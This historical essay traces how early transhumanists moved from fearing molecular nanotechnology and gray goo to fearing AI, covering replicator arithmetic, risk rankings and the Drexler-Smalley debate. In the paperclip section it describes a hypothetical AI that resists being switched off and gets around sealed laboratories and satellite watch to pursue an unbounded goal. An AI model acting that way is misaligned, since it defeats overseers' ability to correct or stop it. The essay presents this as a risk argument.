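# Why early transhumanists stopped fearing nanotechnology and came to fear AI

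## What the extropians and the Foresight Institute feared

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small community of transhumanists argued over email and at conferences about technologies that did not yet exist. They hoped for a great deal from molecular nanotechnology and from artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human, but they also feared these two more than most others. Molecular nanotechnology was a proposed way to build objects by mechanically placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Their successors today rarely discuss the dangers of nanotechnology and focus mostly on those of AI.

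### Who they were

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought the fear of nanotechnology to a wide public. In 1981 he published a technical paper proposing that engineers redesign proteins, the cell's molecular machinery, to hold reactive molecules in exact positions. *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers, described the possible consequences: cheap goods, repair of damaged cells, easy access to space, and several ways the technology could go badly wrong. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to pursue the benefits and prepare for the dangers. *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, made the technical case. According to the institute's own history, *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler now argued from known physics and chemistry and no longer only from the example of living things.

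The extropians were a looser group that gathered around the Extropy Institute and its mailing list from about 1990. Their name plays on entropy, the natural tendency toward decay, which they hoped to defy. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) counts Drexler among them, along with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI.

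Two later organisations drew on this group. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It first aimed to build a smarter-than-human AI and only later to guard against a bad one. Bostrom published a list of risks to humanity's survival in 2002 and started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He hired Sandberg as one of its first researchers and later hired Drexler, and both stayed until it closed in April 2024. By then Drexler had changed subject too. *Eric Drexler*, a biographical entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives AI risk as the focus of his more recent research.

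The extropian and Foresight circles overlapped heavily in the spring of 2000. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) was a first quantitative study of runaway self-copying machines. Freitas worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company whose founder had helped to fund a Foresight prize, and he thanked Yudkowsky for comments on his drafts. The Foresight Institute put the paper on its website. On 13 May the programmer Hal Finney responded on the extropian list in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He raised several concerns but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities. That same month the Foresight Institute opened its blog, Nanodot, and the first post announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI" that could understand and rewrite its own source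 code. The later shift in emphasis from nanotechnology to AI therefore happened largely among people who had known about both all along.

### What an assembler would do

Drexler took his model from the cell. Each cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read a strand of genetic instructions and link amino acids one at a time into the protein those instructions specify. Given a different strand, the same ribosome makes a different protein. Some of these proteins are parts for more ribosomes. To Drexler, this showed that molecular machines can build complicated things to a plan.

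His assembler would be a more general machine of the same kind. It would work roughly like this:

1. A computer tells a molecular arm which piece comes next and where it goes.
2. The arm picks up a reactive fragment, a small group of atoms ready to form a bond.
3. The arm carries the fragment to the chosen spot on the workpiece and presses it there, so that the bond forms at that spot and nowhere else.
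4. The arm withdraws and fetches the next fragment.

The third step is mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a solution and react when they happen to collide the right way. An assembler, by contrast, would choose where the reaction happens and could also use mechanical force to supply energy the reaction lacks, as Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle stress in their 2004 survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler's design for an assembler's arm had about four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip would move at one centimetre per second over arcs of ten nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which allows a million placements a second.

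Drexler expected to get there in steps: first redesigned proteins, then sturdier materials made with their help, and finally machines of diamond-like carbon working in a vacuum. Unlike the proteins in living things, which are soft and work in water among jostling molecules, diamond-like parts would be stiff, so heat would shake them less and the arm's tip would stay closer to where the computer directed it. The vacuum mattered because highly reactive fragments would bond with almost any stray molecule they met on the way. Still, Drexler wrote in *Engines* that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

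Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley later disputed that anyone could.

### Thirty-six doublings

Most of the fear came from the idea that an assembler able to build almost any small structure could presumably build another assembler. To estimate how long a copy might take, Drexler put the arms, simple computer and other parts at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, a billion atoms take 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage, in which he notes that a bacterium in good conditions copies itself about as fast.

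There are 36,000 seconds in ten hours, so one machine working alone would make 36 copies in that time. But each copy makes copies too, and the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times:

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so sixty-nine billion of them would weigh little more than a milligram. After another ten hours of growth at the same rate, the population would weigh about 94 tonnes. Ten hours after that, it would weigh more than every living thing on Earth, which Freitas put at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

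No population keeps doubling like that. The arithmetic assumes that the copying time stays fixed regardless of the supply of raw material or the number of machines. In Drexler's example, the replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals. An illustrated version in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows the machine doing its construction inside itself, in a vacuum, while it absorbs fuel and raw material from a special bath. Growth stops when the bath runs out. Gray goo, the name nanotechnologists gave to runaway replicators consuming the living world, would require a machine that finds its own food outdoors and can digest nearly anything, which would be much harder to build.

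### What the arithmetic leaves out

Freitas first calculated the most that such a machine could do. He assumed a design of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If supplies were unlimited and heat were not a problem, a single machine could turn the biosphere into copies of itself and waste sludge in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then accounted for the physical limits.

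The first constraints are raw material and energy. Rock contains plenty of silicon and aluminium but far too little energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust supplies hundreds of billions of times less power than such machines would need. Living matter offers both carbon and fuel, so the biosphere would be the target, but its composition is a poor match. The diamond-like designs of the time contained about 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, whereas the human body contains about 0.2 percent. Waiting for enough sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, though a careful designer might use less of it. Diamond also stores more energy than the plants and animals it would be made from, so the process might stall before it had used all the carbon.

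The tightest limit is waste heat. Every chemical step releases some, and a planet gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas asked how long the last doubling, the one that consumes the remaining half of the biosphere, must take if the Earth's surface is to stay at or below a temperature *T*:

$$t \approx \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - P_{\text{sun}}}$$

*E* is the heat that the last doubling releases, and *R* is the radius of the Earth. The first term in the denominator is the heat that the surface radiates at temperature *T*, where ε measures how readily the surface emits heat and σ is a physical constant. *P*<sub>sun</sub> is the sunlight that the Earth must radiate away in any case. If building a kilogram of machinery wastes 100 megajoules, Drexler's estimate for methods not specially designed to save energy, and the machines warm the planet by only about 4°C,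 the job takes about 20 months. Machines that worked faster would give off enough heat for any infrared satellite to detect. Even at the boiling point of water, the planet would need at least about twelve days to radiate the heat of the last doubling.

This reassurance depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules, because the time shrinks in proportion to the energy wasted. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory reduce the figure to 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take about 14 hours at the same 4°C of warming. Freitas answered that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that an omnivorous machine would probably be among the more wasteful ones. He also relied on people watching for the heat and having defences ready, some of them built with nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. He therefore had good grounds for rejecting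 the idea that such machines could consume the world in an afternoon, but he did not show, or claim to have shown, that the danger was impossible.

### Accident, attack and arms race

It is easy to run three different worries together under the name of gray goo.

The first is an accident in which a replicator escapes from a laboratory and goes on copying itself. In *Engines*, Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" reducing the biosphere to dust in days, and warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, suggested that researchers could run any small experiment inside sealed laboratories, while manufacturers outside could make only approved products. Freitas thought the accident highly unlikely because a machine that could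 consume every kind of living matter would have so many parts to get right that someone would have to build it deliberately, over a long time.

Deliberate release is harder to dismiss than an accident. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single spot would need about a month to cover the globe, but Freitas estimated that an attacker who seeded a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to about 40 minutes. The attacker wouldn't need to convert the biosphere into anything, either. Freitas thought the best strategy would be for the replicators to multiply quietly up to some critical number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. During the quiet phase, defenders would have several advantages, including that wrecking a complicated machine generally takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction started, the only advantage they would fully keep would be what they had prepared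 in advance. He therefore called for constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building self-sufficient replicators in non-biological hardware.

The third worry was an unstable arms race, which could happen without any grey goo. A country normally takes years to build a fleet or a missile force, and its rivals can see it coming. If factories could copy themselves in hours and then make weapons, a small lead in the laboratory might become a decisive military lead before anyone could respond. Each side would then have a reason to rush and, if it thought it was about to lose, to strike first. Drexler doubted that bans would help, since they would push the work underground or offshore. He preferred open development by a large consortium, so that no country would need to suspect another of arming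 in secret. He and his co-authors also worried that the cheap surveillance equipment that might catch a private attacker would serve an oppressive government just as well.

These worries are independent of each other. Drexler, who came to regret the gray goo image, later replaced the swarm of free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, fed with pure industrial chemicals. Such a factory cannot get loose and consume a forest, but it could still make weapons.

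### A powerful system with the wrong goal

In its chapter on dangers, *Engines* already named replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. A general ability to arrange atoms is of little use without knowing which arrangements are worth making, and Drexler also expected machine intelligence to take over much of that design work. He left open whether such machines would ever be conscious.

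Bostrom proposed a thought experiment in the early 2000s that shows the danger of AI in its simplest form. As Ough retells it, someone gives a very capable AI the task of improving the output of a paperclip factory. The AI improves itself because a cleverer version would make more paperclips, and it takes more metal, energy and land for the same reason. The goal has no limit, so the AI ends up turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip manufacturing facilities. It does this because its goal left out everything else its makers cared about, not out of malice.

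The outcome looks a lot like gray goo. But an escaped replicator only copies itself, so the people fighting it can study it and prepare a defence it can't anticipate. An AI that plans better than its opponents could foresee the sealed laboratory and the satellite watch, and would have a reason to get around both, since it couldn't make more paperclips if people switched it off. So the goal it is given before it becomes powerful matters much more than the defences around it. Yudkowsky, whose early excitement about AI had by then turned to terror, called an AI with reliably good goals "Friendly AI", though most researchers now say "aligned".

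## How nanotechnology and AI were ranked from 1986 to the 2020s

In 1986 Drexler named replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to life but did not rank them. The earliest dated rankings come from the extropian mailing list at the end of the 1990s. Its members wrote quickly and mostly for each other, so they were probably blunter than they would have been in print.

### A forecasting game in January 1999

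At the start of 1999, list member Bryan Moss suggested that people describe the next few major technologies for fun. Yudkowsky, who was 19, replied on 5 January with *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He picked three: collaborative filtering (software that pools many people's judgements to find what suits each of them), "neurohacking" (altering the brain to make people think better) and nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, whereas he thought neurohacking would bring religious riots and government bans.

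He called nanotechnology a wild card that could appear at any time. He predicted that its first uses would be entirely destructive, because researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew and somebody would use it to reduce the Earth to gray goo. Nanotechnology could also supply a computer powerful enough to run a seed AI, but he thought that a seed AI designed for such a computer would need months of debugging, and that somebody would destroy the world in the meantime. He therefore wanted to build the AI first, through an open-source project on the scale of Linux that he would oversee. As a stopgap, he proposed that nanotechnology researchers work in threes and take the best available truth tests. Ideally, they would also keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought this unlikely.

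He concluded that the best hope was a seed AI and that the "most probable kill" was gray goo or a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He predicted that the outcome would be settled by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

Billy Brown, another list member, objected that the Foresight people took gray goo seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), shows that he worried more about weapons than accidents. Drexler had proposed "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the planet. Yudkowsky thought these might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to "red goo", replicators built as weapons. He also thought that nuclear deterrence would not carry over, because preparations would be harder to see and a first strike would offer a greater advantage.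 A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might attack before it was too late. He called Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* the only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen.

Brown had been thinking of accidents, and he agreed that war was different. In his reply of 6 January, *RE: Major Technologies* (1999), he argued that the outcome depends on when engineers learn to automate design. If they learn long before the first assembler is built, the first army to use nanotechnology would have a lead of a few weeks, enough for overwhelming dominance. Brown doubted that the leader would act decisively enough to use it. He expected a very short arms race instead, and then a war that only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders would survive. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology arrive together, he thought governments would have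 time to adjust and a good chance of avoiding war.

Other members disagreed about whether gray goo was dangerous. Eugene Leitl found the "non-believers" frightening and wanted a nanotechnology version of computer emergency response teams. Brown (1999) quoted him and replied that his own doubts came from engineering and military science. Spike Jones compared the doubters to early microscope users who discover anthrax and decide that anything so tiny must be harmless. Max M (1999) sided with the doubters in *Re: Major Technologies*, arguing that if a simple machine could copy itself without limit, nature would probably have produced one already.

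### The "70%" figure

Yudkowsky put numbers on his fears two months later. Den Otter (1999) quoted them on 25 March, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, to dispute them. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic date for a seed AI that surpassed humans was 2020, and he expected nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnology, before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, and he thought nanowar could come as early as 2003.

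People now often cite this as a forecast of a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, attributes a different forecast to him, a 70% chance that somebody would develop nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015. Neither version matches the passage that den Otter quoted, in which 30% is humanity's chance of surviving everything, 2003 is the earliest date for a war, and 2015 is the more realistic one.

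"Everything" included AI. The next day Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted Yudkowsky calling humanity's treatment by superhuman minds a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Yudkowsky added that this coinflip chance was ten times larger than all the other happy outcomes put together. The two statements allow a rough reconstruction. Let *p* be the probability that a superhuman mind arrives before something else kills everyone, and take the 30% at face value:

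$$0.30 \approx \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{p}{2}, \qquad p \approx 0.55$$

On these numbers, superhuman minds kill everyone in about 27% of cases, and other disasters, mainly nanotechnology, do so in about 43%. Yudkowsky never did this calculation, and he may not have meant the two remarks to fit together. Still, it's hard to read them as assigning the whole 70% to nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky was already afraid of AI in 1999, but he preferred it to nanotechnology. In a message of 25 March, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he wrote that, given a choice between "ravenous goo" and a superhuman "Power", he would gamble on the Power's benevolence, since there was no chance of the goo deciding not to eat you. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, put the chance of AI turning out well at between 10% and 70%. He admitted that he had pulled his earlier figure of 30% "out of the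 air", but he was willing to defend the range. He argued that an estimate below 10% would need definite knowledge that nobody had, while one above 70% would ignore how much was unknowable and the puzzling absence of any sign of other civilisations.

Yudkowsky's other writings of the period gave similar dates. In one essay, he predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and reported that Drexler's own rough estimate was 2013. Ben Garfinkel (2022) later cited this essay as evidence of overconfidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

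### The member who feared AI more

Den Otter, by contrast, considered AI more dangerous than nanotechnology. In March 1999 he criticised Yudkowsky for overestimating nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimating minds beyond anyone's imagination. By November he was "pretty sure" that if a fully rational AI came first, the chance of it killing everyone was more than 99%. If nanotechnology came first, he thought people would have a fighting chance, especially if they immediately started planning a space programme so that some could escape.

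In *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)* (1999), Yudkowsky responded by asking who is more likely to be completely wrong about a controversial question with no evidence at hand, someone who is 70% sure or someone who is 99% sure. He also pointed out that surviving nanotechnology would only delay the encounter with a greater intelligence, as den Otter had admitted.

Den Otter and Yudkowsky were still arguing in March 2000. Den Otter wrote that nanotechnology was just another tool, whereas an AI smarter than humans had a "mind of its own", which made it unpredictable and therefore bad technology by the ordinary transhumanist standard. Yudkowsky said den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. He worried that a ban would only delay AI until a "nanocatastrophe" had wiped out most of humanity or all life in the solar system (quoted by a pseudonymous list member, Technotranscendence, 2000, in *Re: Otter vs.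 Yudkowsky: Both!*). But he also granted a "significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out, which he thought everybody would have to face sooner or later (quoted by den Otter, 2000, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*).

Brown feared neither technology very much. He expected humanity to cope with the new technologies even without an early AI, and he had never heard a story of AI disaster that made sense to him.

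Eight people wrote these messages, and two of them did most of the arguing about AI. Most members of the list did not post a ranking, and there is no way to know whether they sided with Yudkowsky, den Otter or Brown. Yudkowsky's posts also get far more attention today than anybody else's because he later became famous. The archive is good evidence that intelligent people held all three positions in 1999, but poor evidence of what a typical extropian believed.

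### Bill Joy brings both fears to *Wired*

In April 2000 the worry reached a much larger audience through someone outside the list, Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could all copy themselves. Joy contrasted this with a bomb, which blows up only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough for the new technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals.

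Joy did not rank the three. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years" and an intelligent robot possible by 2030. One piece of news strongly influenced both dates. Joy had admired *Engines* in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits whose parts are single molecules, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for another thirty years and become a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also changed his mind about assemblers. But the news was much better evidence for faster computers than for gray goo, because a molecule that works as a switch is a long way from a machine that builds things out of molecules.

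Joy's fear of robots also differed from the fear of an AI with a badly chosen goal. He took it partly from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space, much as placental mammals from North America had displaced South America's marsupials. He also borrowed his overall odds, which did not separate nanotechnology from AI. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 percent, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of coming through.

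Some of Joy's readers had been frightened by nanotechnology long before they read him. A nanotechnology enthusiast who answered him in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* recalled being seriously depressed for months after reading *Engines*, fearing that gray goo would destroy civilisation more thoroughly than nuclear war could.

### Bostrom's ranking of sudden extinctions

The most careful early ranking is Bostrom's. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He divided such risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that cause extinction, and he listed them roughly in order of how probable he thought they were:

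1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (gray goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first for three main reasons. A destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, so there would probably be a period when nothing could stop an attack. Governments would struggle to control the technology because it needed neither rare isotopes nor big, conspicuous factories. And even with a defence against terrorists, states might destroy each other in the kind of unstable arms race that had worried Drexler. He ranked accidents with nanotechnology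 five places lower because engineers could do a lot to prevent them, such as making replicators depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild or designing them so that almost any mutation stopped them working.

Bostrom gave superintelligence a single paragraph. His example was an AI that turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed the problem.

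Bostrom said the order was a basis for discussion and not a firm assertion. It covers only the bangs, but flawed superintelligence also appears among the "shrieks", futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but realises only a narrow sliver of what was possible and desirable. The list therefore does not show how dangerous he thought AI was overall. It also does not show how far apart he thought first and fourth place were.

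The original audience may also have mattered. On 12 May 2001 Bostrom announced *Existential Risks* (2001) to the extropians as a presentable version of a paper he had given at the latest Foresight gathering. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the Foresight Institute's site, he wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute and noted that he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. A speaker at a nanotechnology meeting would naturally emphasize nanotechnology, but Bostrom kept that emphasis when he wrote for general readers. His encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* lists nanotechnology disaster first and AI takeover fifth, and gives AI takeover one sentence, though he did not present the list as a ranking.

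### Level at five percent

Nanotechnology specialists were still confident in the mid-2000s. In April 2005 Doug Lenat, who had spent years entering common-sense facts by hand into an AI system called Cyc, told *New Scientist* that a singularity, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, was less than ten years away. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think tank, commented on his forecast in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Its staff wrote that they were not experts on AI and could not say how soon human-level machines would come, if ever. But they considered themselves experts on nanotechnology and felt safe in stating that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was "likely to be developed within the next ten years". They did not predict which would arrive first, and neither had arrived by 2015.

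In 2008, nanotechnology and AI had roughly equal standing as dangers at Oxford. That July, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which 25 experts discussed the gravest dangers of the century, with chapters on both technologies. The same month, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on the subject. On its last morning, Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and then Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke about molecular manufacturing.

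The organisers also asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
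| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied in this survey as the most likely single causes of extinction among those listed, with all wars combined close behind at 4%. People tend to remember the whole survey as a tie, but the typical respondent thought nanotechnology weapons were two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion.

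The AI row has an odd feature. The median is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to finish everybody off. They seem to have imagined nanotechnology weapons more like other weapons, which can kill enormous numbers and still leave survivors. (These are medians of separate answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

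Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected cognitive biases to distort the rest. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe. But they were close to the right group to ask how this community compared the two technologies, and there were more of them than the handful of people who argued on the mailing list.

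### How nanotechnology dropped out

A year later, Bostrom (2009) still treated the two as comparable, naming biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as the sources of the century's most severe existential risks. He thought nanotechnology might make possible weapons far more destructive than either hydrogen bombs or germ warfare.

By about 2011, Yudkowsky had reversed his order and ranked AI above nanotechnology as a danger. In an online argument with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, he put the odds of badly made AI wiping people out at "easily larger than 10%". He said that if someone could show the odds were below 1%, AI would be the wrong place to spend extra effort, and neglected dangers such as nanotechnology would matter more.

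People could consider AI the greater danger and still expect nanotechnology to arrive first. In *So why isn't for example nanotechnology a more likely and therefore bigger existential risk than AGI?*, an exchange on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, one commenter understood the Singularity Institute to believe that self-replicating nanotechnology would probably arrive before human-level AI. The commenter suggested that AI might still be worse because almost any mistake in an AI could be fatal, whereas the danger of gray goo lies specifically in nanotechnology's self-copying mechanism.

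Bostrom's next major book, *Superintelligence* (2014), was about AI alone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years from each of the main dangers. He gave AI that does not share human goals 1 in 10, the highest figure for any single danger, and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. He discussed nanotechnology only briefly and did not estimate its risk separately. He included it among the "other" risks of human origin, which he put at 1 in 50 combined.

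Recent lists of priorities place AI even further above nanotechnology. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on, puts AI at the top. Much further down, it has a short profile of atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for Drexler's technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention nanotechnology. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (January 2026) reported that four of the best-known voices from the extropian list, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, had recently met again online and debated AI.

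The main dated comparisons are these:

| Year | Source | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Basic threat, unranked | Basic threat, unranked |
| January 1999 | Yudkowsky | Most probable cause of extinction | Best hope |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky, quoted by den Otter | Nanowar before 2015 | Seed AI in 2020 |
| November 1999 | Den Otter, quoted by Yudkowsky | "Fighting chance" if it comes first | Over 99% chance of death if it comes first |
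| 2000 | Joy | Assemblers likely within 20 years; unranked | Intelligent robots possible by 2030; unranked |
| 2002 | Bostrom | 1st (misuse) and 6th (accident) | 4th |
| 2005 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Likely within ten years | No view |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% (weapons) and 0.5% (accident) | 5% |
| About 2011 | Yudkowsky | More important only if AI risk is tiny | Over 10% |
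| 2020 | Ord | No separate figure | 1 in 10 |

The rows measure different things, such as the date of the first assembler or the probability of extinction, and Bostrom's rank of fourth is compatible with almost any probability. The people also differ. Ord was not on the extropian list in 1999, so some of the shift may come from new people joining the discussion rather than from anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky is the clearest case of one person reversing the order. The 2008 survey makes it hard to date the wider group's change much before that year, which was more than two decades after *Engines* and well after the best-known attacks on Drexler's chemistry.

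## The view that nanotechnology faded because the engineering stalled

The simplest explanation of the change is that nobody built an assembler. In *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, Bouchard (2023) asked readers of the EA Forum why people no longer discussed a danger that had ranked near the top fifteen years earlier. Peter McCluskey replied that progress had been much slower than the people who feared nanotechnology had expected. A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered that research had stalled in about 2010, before anyone managed to place two carbon atoms on a carbon surface.

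The case for this explanation rests largely on dates. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought it likely by 2015. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. None of this happened, and people who had feared an assembler by 2015 had good reason to worry less in 2016. The order of events also fits, since respondents to the 2008 survey still rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. The main project to build with diamond got its only laboratory team that year and faded out in the early 2010s, shortly before Bostrom published a book about AI alone.

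Some people who worry a great deal about AI accept this account of the science. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a long investigation of the field. He wrote that Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had thought ordinary human science would reach atomically precise manufacturing within our lifetimes, and that this view now seemed "probably wrong".

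But AI fell behind schedule as well. Yudkowsky had wanted to finish a seed AI by 2010, and Lenat said in 2005 that the singularity was less than ten years away. Neither happened, yet fear of AI was growing by 2015, so missed deadlines alone can't explain the change. The difference was probably that AI researchers kept producing visible partial successes in image recognition, translation and games in the 2010s, while the people trying to build with single molecules had almost nothing to show. People can safely forget about assemblers if the work stalled because assemblers break the laws of physics, but not if it stalled because one small team tried and gave up.

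### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known critic, started out as an enthusiastic reader. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and said that reading *Engines* in 1991 had set off his own work in nanotechnology. But he did not believe in assemblers. In a 1997 interview with the *Los Angeles Times*, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he was already talking about two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He made the argument at length in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, where he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear.

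The strength of a chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so an arm that adds one atom to a structure also disturbs the atoms around it. Smalley concluded that the machine would have to control all of those atoms at once, with a separate arm for each. The fat fingers problem is that the arms won't all fit, because they are made of atoms too and the space where the reaction happens is only about a nanometre across. The sticky fingers problem is that the atoms of the arm will bond to the atom it carries, so the arm often can't release it in the right place.

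The extropians already knew these objections and had continued to worry about nanotechnology. When Finney posted the passage to their list in August 2001, he remarked that it held nothing really new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and several colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two partners, so one can be fixed to a surface while a single tool brings the other. They granted that some fragments would stick to some tools but saw no reason to think that all of them would. They also cited the ribosome, which positions and releases amino acids as it makes proteins and could not do so if both problems were fundamental.

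In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the two men as among nanotechnology's biggest advocates, divided over whether assemblers were physically possible. In his first letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. He wrote that an assembler would position reactive molecules rather than handle atoms one by one, and that, like enzymes and ribosomes, it would not need "Smalley fingers".

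Smalley accepted the comparison, but asked where an assembler would get its enzyme-like tools and how it would detect when one was damaged. He added that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things make many materials, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler meant a chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme's but worked without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, since chemists had failed to find one for centuries. The Foresight Institute treated this letter as a concession, because Smalley now agreed that an assembler with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry.

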